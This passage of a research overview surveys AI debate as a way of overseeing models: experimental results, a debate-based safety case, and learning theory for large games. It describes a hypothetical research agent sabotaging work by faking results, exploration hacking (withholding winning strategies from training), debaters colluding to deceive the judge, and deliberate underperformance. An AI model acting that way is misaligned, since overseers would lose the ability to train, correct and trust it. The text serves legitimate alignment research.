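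The two results may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions may still leave flaws that a fixed critic can catch, whereas thousands of training steps give Alice time to learn what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment make a similar point about their own null result. Their method can't find a refutation that the model wouldn't write in 50 attempts, and discovering such refutations might take training. They also used only 28 questions, and their estimates became noisier the harder they selected, so they could have missed a small benefit.

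### Debates without training

Other experiments test whether debate between existing models helps a judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. A critic said whether the answer was right and was free to agree with the first model. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

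| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, debate gets most of its power from many rounds of narrowing down a dispute. The result is only weak evidence against that theory, because these debates had just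 two rounds of speeches and no rule for splitting a claim into parts.

Carro and colleagues also found that results vary with the judge. When the model judges were not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly below chance. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, and judges saw each debate in both orders, because earlier researchers had found that judges could favour the second speaker.

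Older experiments made it easier for debate to help by hiding evidence from the judge. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Debates of one or two turns had not helped people much on these questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) then tested longer debates between people, and the honest side won 84 per cent of the time. When judges instead heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74 per cent of the time. Debate was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but more skilled single advisers misled judges more.

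Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. The honest model won 76 per cent of debates before model judges and 88 per cent before human ones. Making both debaters more persuasive helped the honest side more. In the same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on QuALITY by self-play, which also made the judge more accurate.

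Much of this benefit may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The honest side's success depended on the task, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, but only modestly.

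These studies treated speaking order differently. Carro and colleagues cite Michael and Khan for the practice of swapping the two arguments. In Kenton's 2024 study, the second debater could read the first's argument from the same round, which may have given it an advantage.

### The safety case and its assumption about convergence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI published in 2025, shows how much such an argument would depend on training. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets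 the data centre.

The company trains the agent through debate, looks for evidence that it hasn't held back during training, and keeps training it on debates about its work after deployment. To call it safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
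3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

The last claim requires that a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it makes ten mistakes on average. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the mistakes serve a single plan. The claim therefore holds only if sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions.

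The theorems on debate bear on the second claim. To support the first, which is about training, Buhl and colleagues would prove that feasible debaters can reach an equilibrium and then check that further training brings little improvement. That check shows only that small changes to the models no longer help. Bob may still have a very different way of arguing that would beat Alice, and the company has to rule that out.

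They acknowledge that their evidence on this last point is weak. A computer can find the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game efficiently when the game is small enough to write out as a table, but a debate is far too large for that. It is uncertain whether ordinary training methods can find one in a realistic time. Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main danger is exploration hacking, though they call this ranking of the dangers "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know a good objection but never use it, because he doesn't want people to learn about it.

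A company would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back any strong attack. Another is to have a trusted model generate many arguments and check whether the best ones beat the trained model's own. Nobody yet knows how to obtain a reliable guarantee. Brown, Kirch and colleagues made models underperform on purpose and found that debate training was slow to correct this when the judge was weak or the debates were long.

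Critics of the sketch replied that a complete exploration guarantee might be nearly as hard as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a long password that the judge could check. Revealing it would win the debate, but no feasible amount of trial and error would find it. To guarantee that the model isn't withholding the password, developers would need a way to make it reveal anything it knows. This criticism is strongest against a guarantee that has to cover every secret. Buhl and colleagues ask only for evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, but a model that withholds one decisive objection might be giving up that much.

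Critics also expected debaters to keep improving throughout training, which would leave no obvious point at which to declare an equilibrium. Others worried that Alice and Bob might cooperate to deceive the judge. Defenders of the sketch replied that Bob gives up a win if he hides a flaw in Alice's argument, so evidence that no better strategy remains is also evidence against collusion. The argument therefore depends even more on the exploration guarantee.

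### Learning in games too large to list

Game theorists measure learning in a repeated game by regret, which compares what a player earned with what the best single action would have earned if played every time:

regret after T rounds = (total from the best fixed action) − (total earned).

In a zero-sum game, if each player's regret per round falls to ε and both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. Low regret therefore brings the average strategies close to equilibrium, as in the cycling game, even if the latest strategies are far from it.

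Standard methods keep a score for each action, which is hopeless in a debate. If a statement takes 1,000 bits to write, there are N = 2^1,000 possible statements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask whether a player could learn with help from an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. (This oracle stands for a capable AI system, not for human judgement.)

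Such an oracle isn't enough by itself. A player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable, like the debaters who went round in a circle, and regret can grow with the square root of N. Adding random noise to the scores before asking for the best reply fixes this. Regret then grows only in proportion to

√(T × ln N).

With N = 2^1,000, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, regret per round falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds. That is many debates, but far fewer than the number of statements. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also limits the regret from not having replaced one action with another every time it was played, but this matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum.

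This result relies heavily on the oracle. In response to Alice's ten intervals, for example, the oracle would have to name the one that contains a factor. The theorem shows that the number of possible statements need not prevent learning, provided that an oracle can already search through them.

Chen and colleagues also added noise to 100 debates about easier QuALITY questions. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, who couldn't see the passage. In one version, each debater saw the judge's scores with random errors added, and the debaters chose their words with some randomness. The judge was right more often than in debates without noise (p = 0.045). This evidence is weak because the test was one-tailed (a two-tailed test would give about 0.09) and the researchers compared three noisy versions with the control. The debaters also learned nothing from one question to the next, so the experiment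 didn't test whether repeated play approaches an equilibrium.

### An experiment that would bear on the guarantee

All these experiments measure how often the honest side wins, or how often the trained model is right, against the opponents that the researchers tried. A guarantee concerns the worst opponent. If V(h, y) is the payoff of an honest strategy h against an opponent y, then

min of V(h, y) over all opponents ≤ min of V(h, y) over the opponents tried.

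A long run of wins can't prove that an honest debater is guaranteed to win, although an experiment can show that a supposed guarantee is false. If an honest debater wins 1,000 debates out of 1,000, we can be 95 per cent confident that it loses to those opponents less than 0.3 per cent of the time, but a new opponent might still beat it every time. The runs without a word limit gave a negative result by producing a Bob who could beat correct solutions almost at will.

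No experiment described here tested the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues or its successor by Li and colleagues. Guan and Hou's failure with small models in the two roles is weak evidence about whether larger models could reach the equilibrium.

The successor protocol would be easier to test because it specifies exactly what an honest Bob does. Researchers could program him instead of training him, then train Alice to defend false claims against him with as much computing power as they had available. With two rounds and a limit of 4 on ρ, he should catch a false claim in at least one of every 16 debates on average, whatever she has learned. Over 10,000 debates, that means at least 625 catches, give or take about 25. If Alice got the number down to 500, one of the theorem's assumptions would have failed. The most likely explanation would be that she had learned to build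 her arguments from questions that the judge gets wrong.

The researchers could then swap the roles and train Bob to attack an honest Alice whose claims are true and whose arguments stay within the limit. She should never lose, so every loss would point to a question the judge had answered wrongly. Repeating both tests with ten times as much training would show whether the opponent was still finding new weaknesses. Training new opponents from scratch would also show this, since a single training run may never find the winning attack.

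Ordinary free-text debates have no such predicted number, but researchers can check whether the judge reached the right verdict for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) helps with this by providing long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts have marked or described specific errors. Bob's success would be more likely to carry over to harder questions if he usually won by pointing to the marked error. If he won just as often by complaining about something else, his win rate would mainly measure how easily he could persuade that judge.
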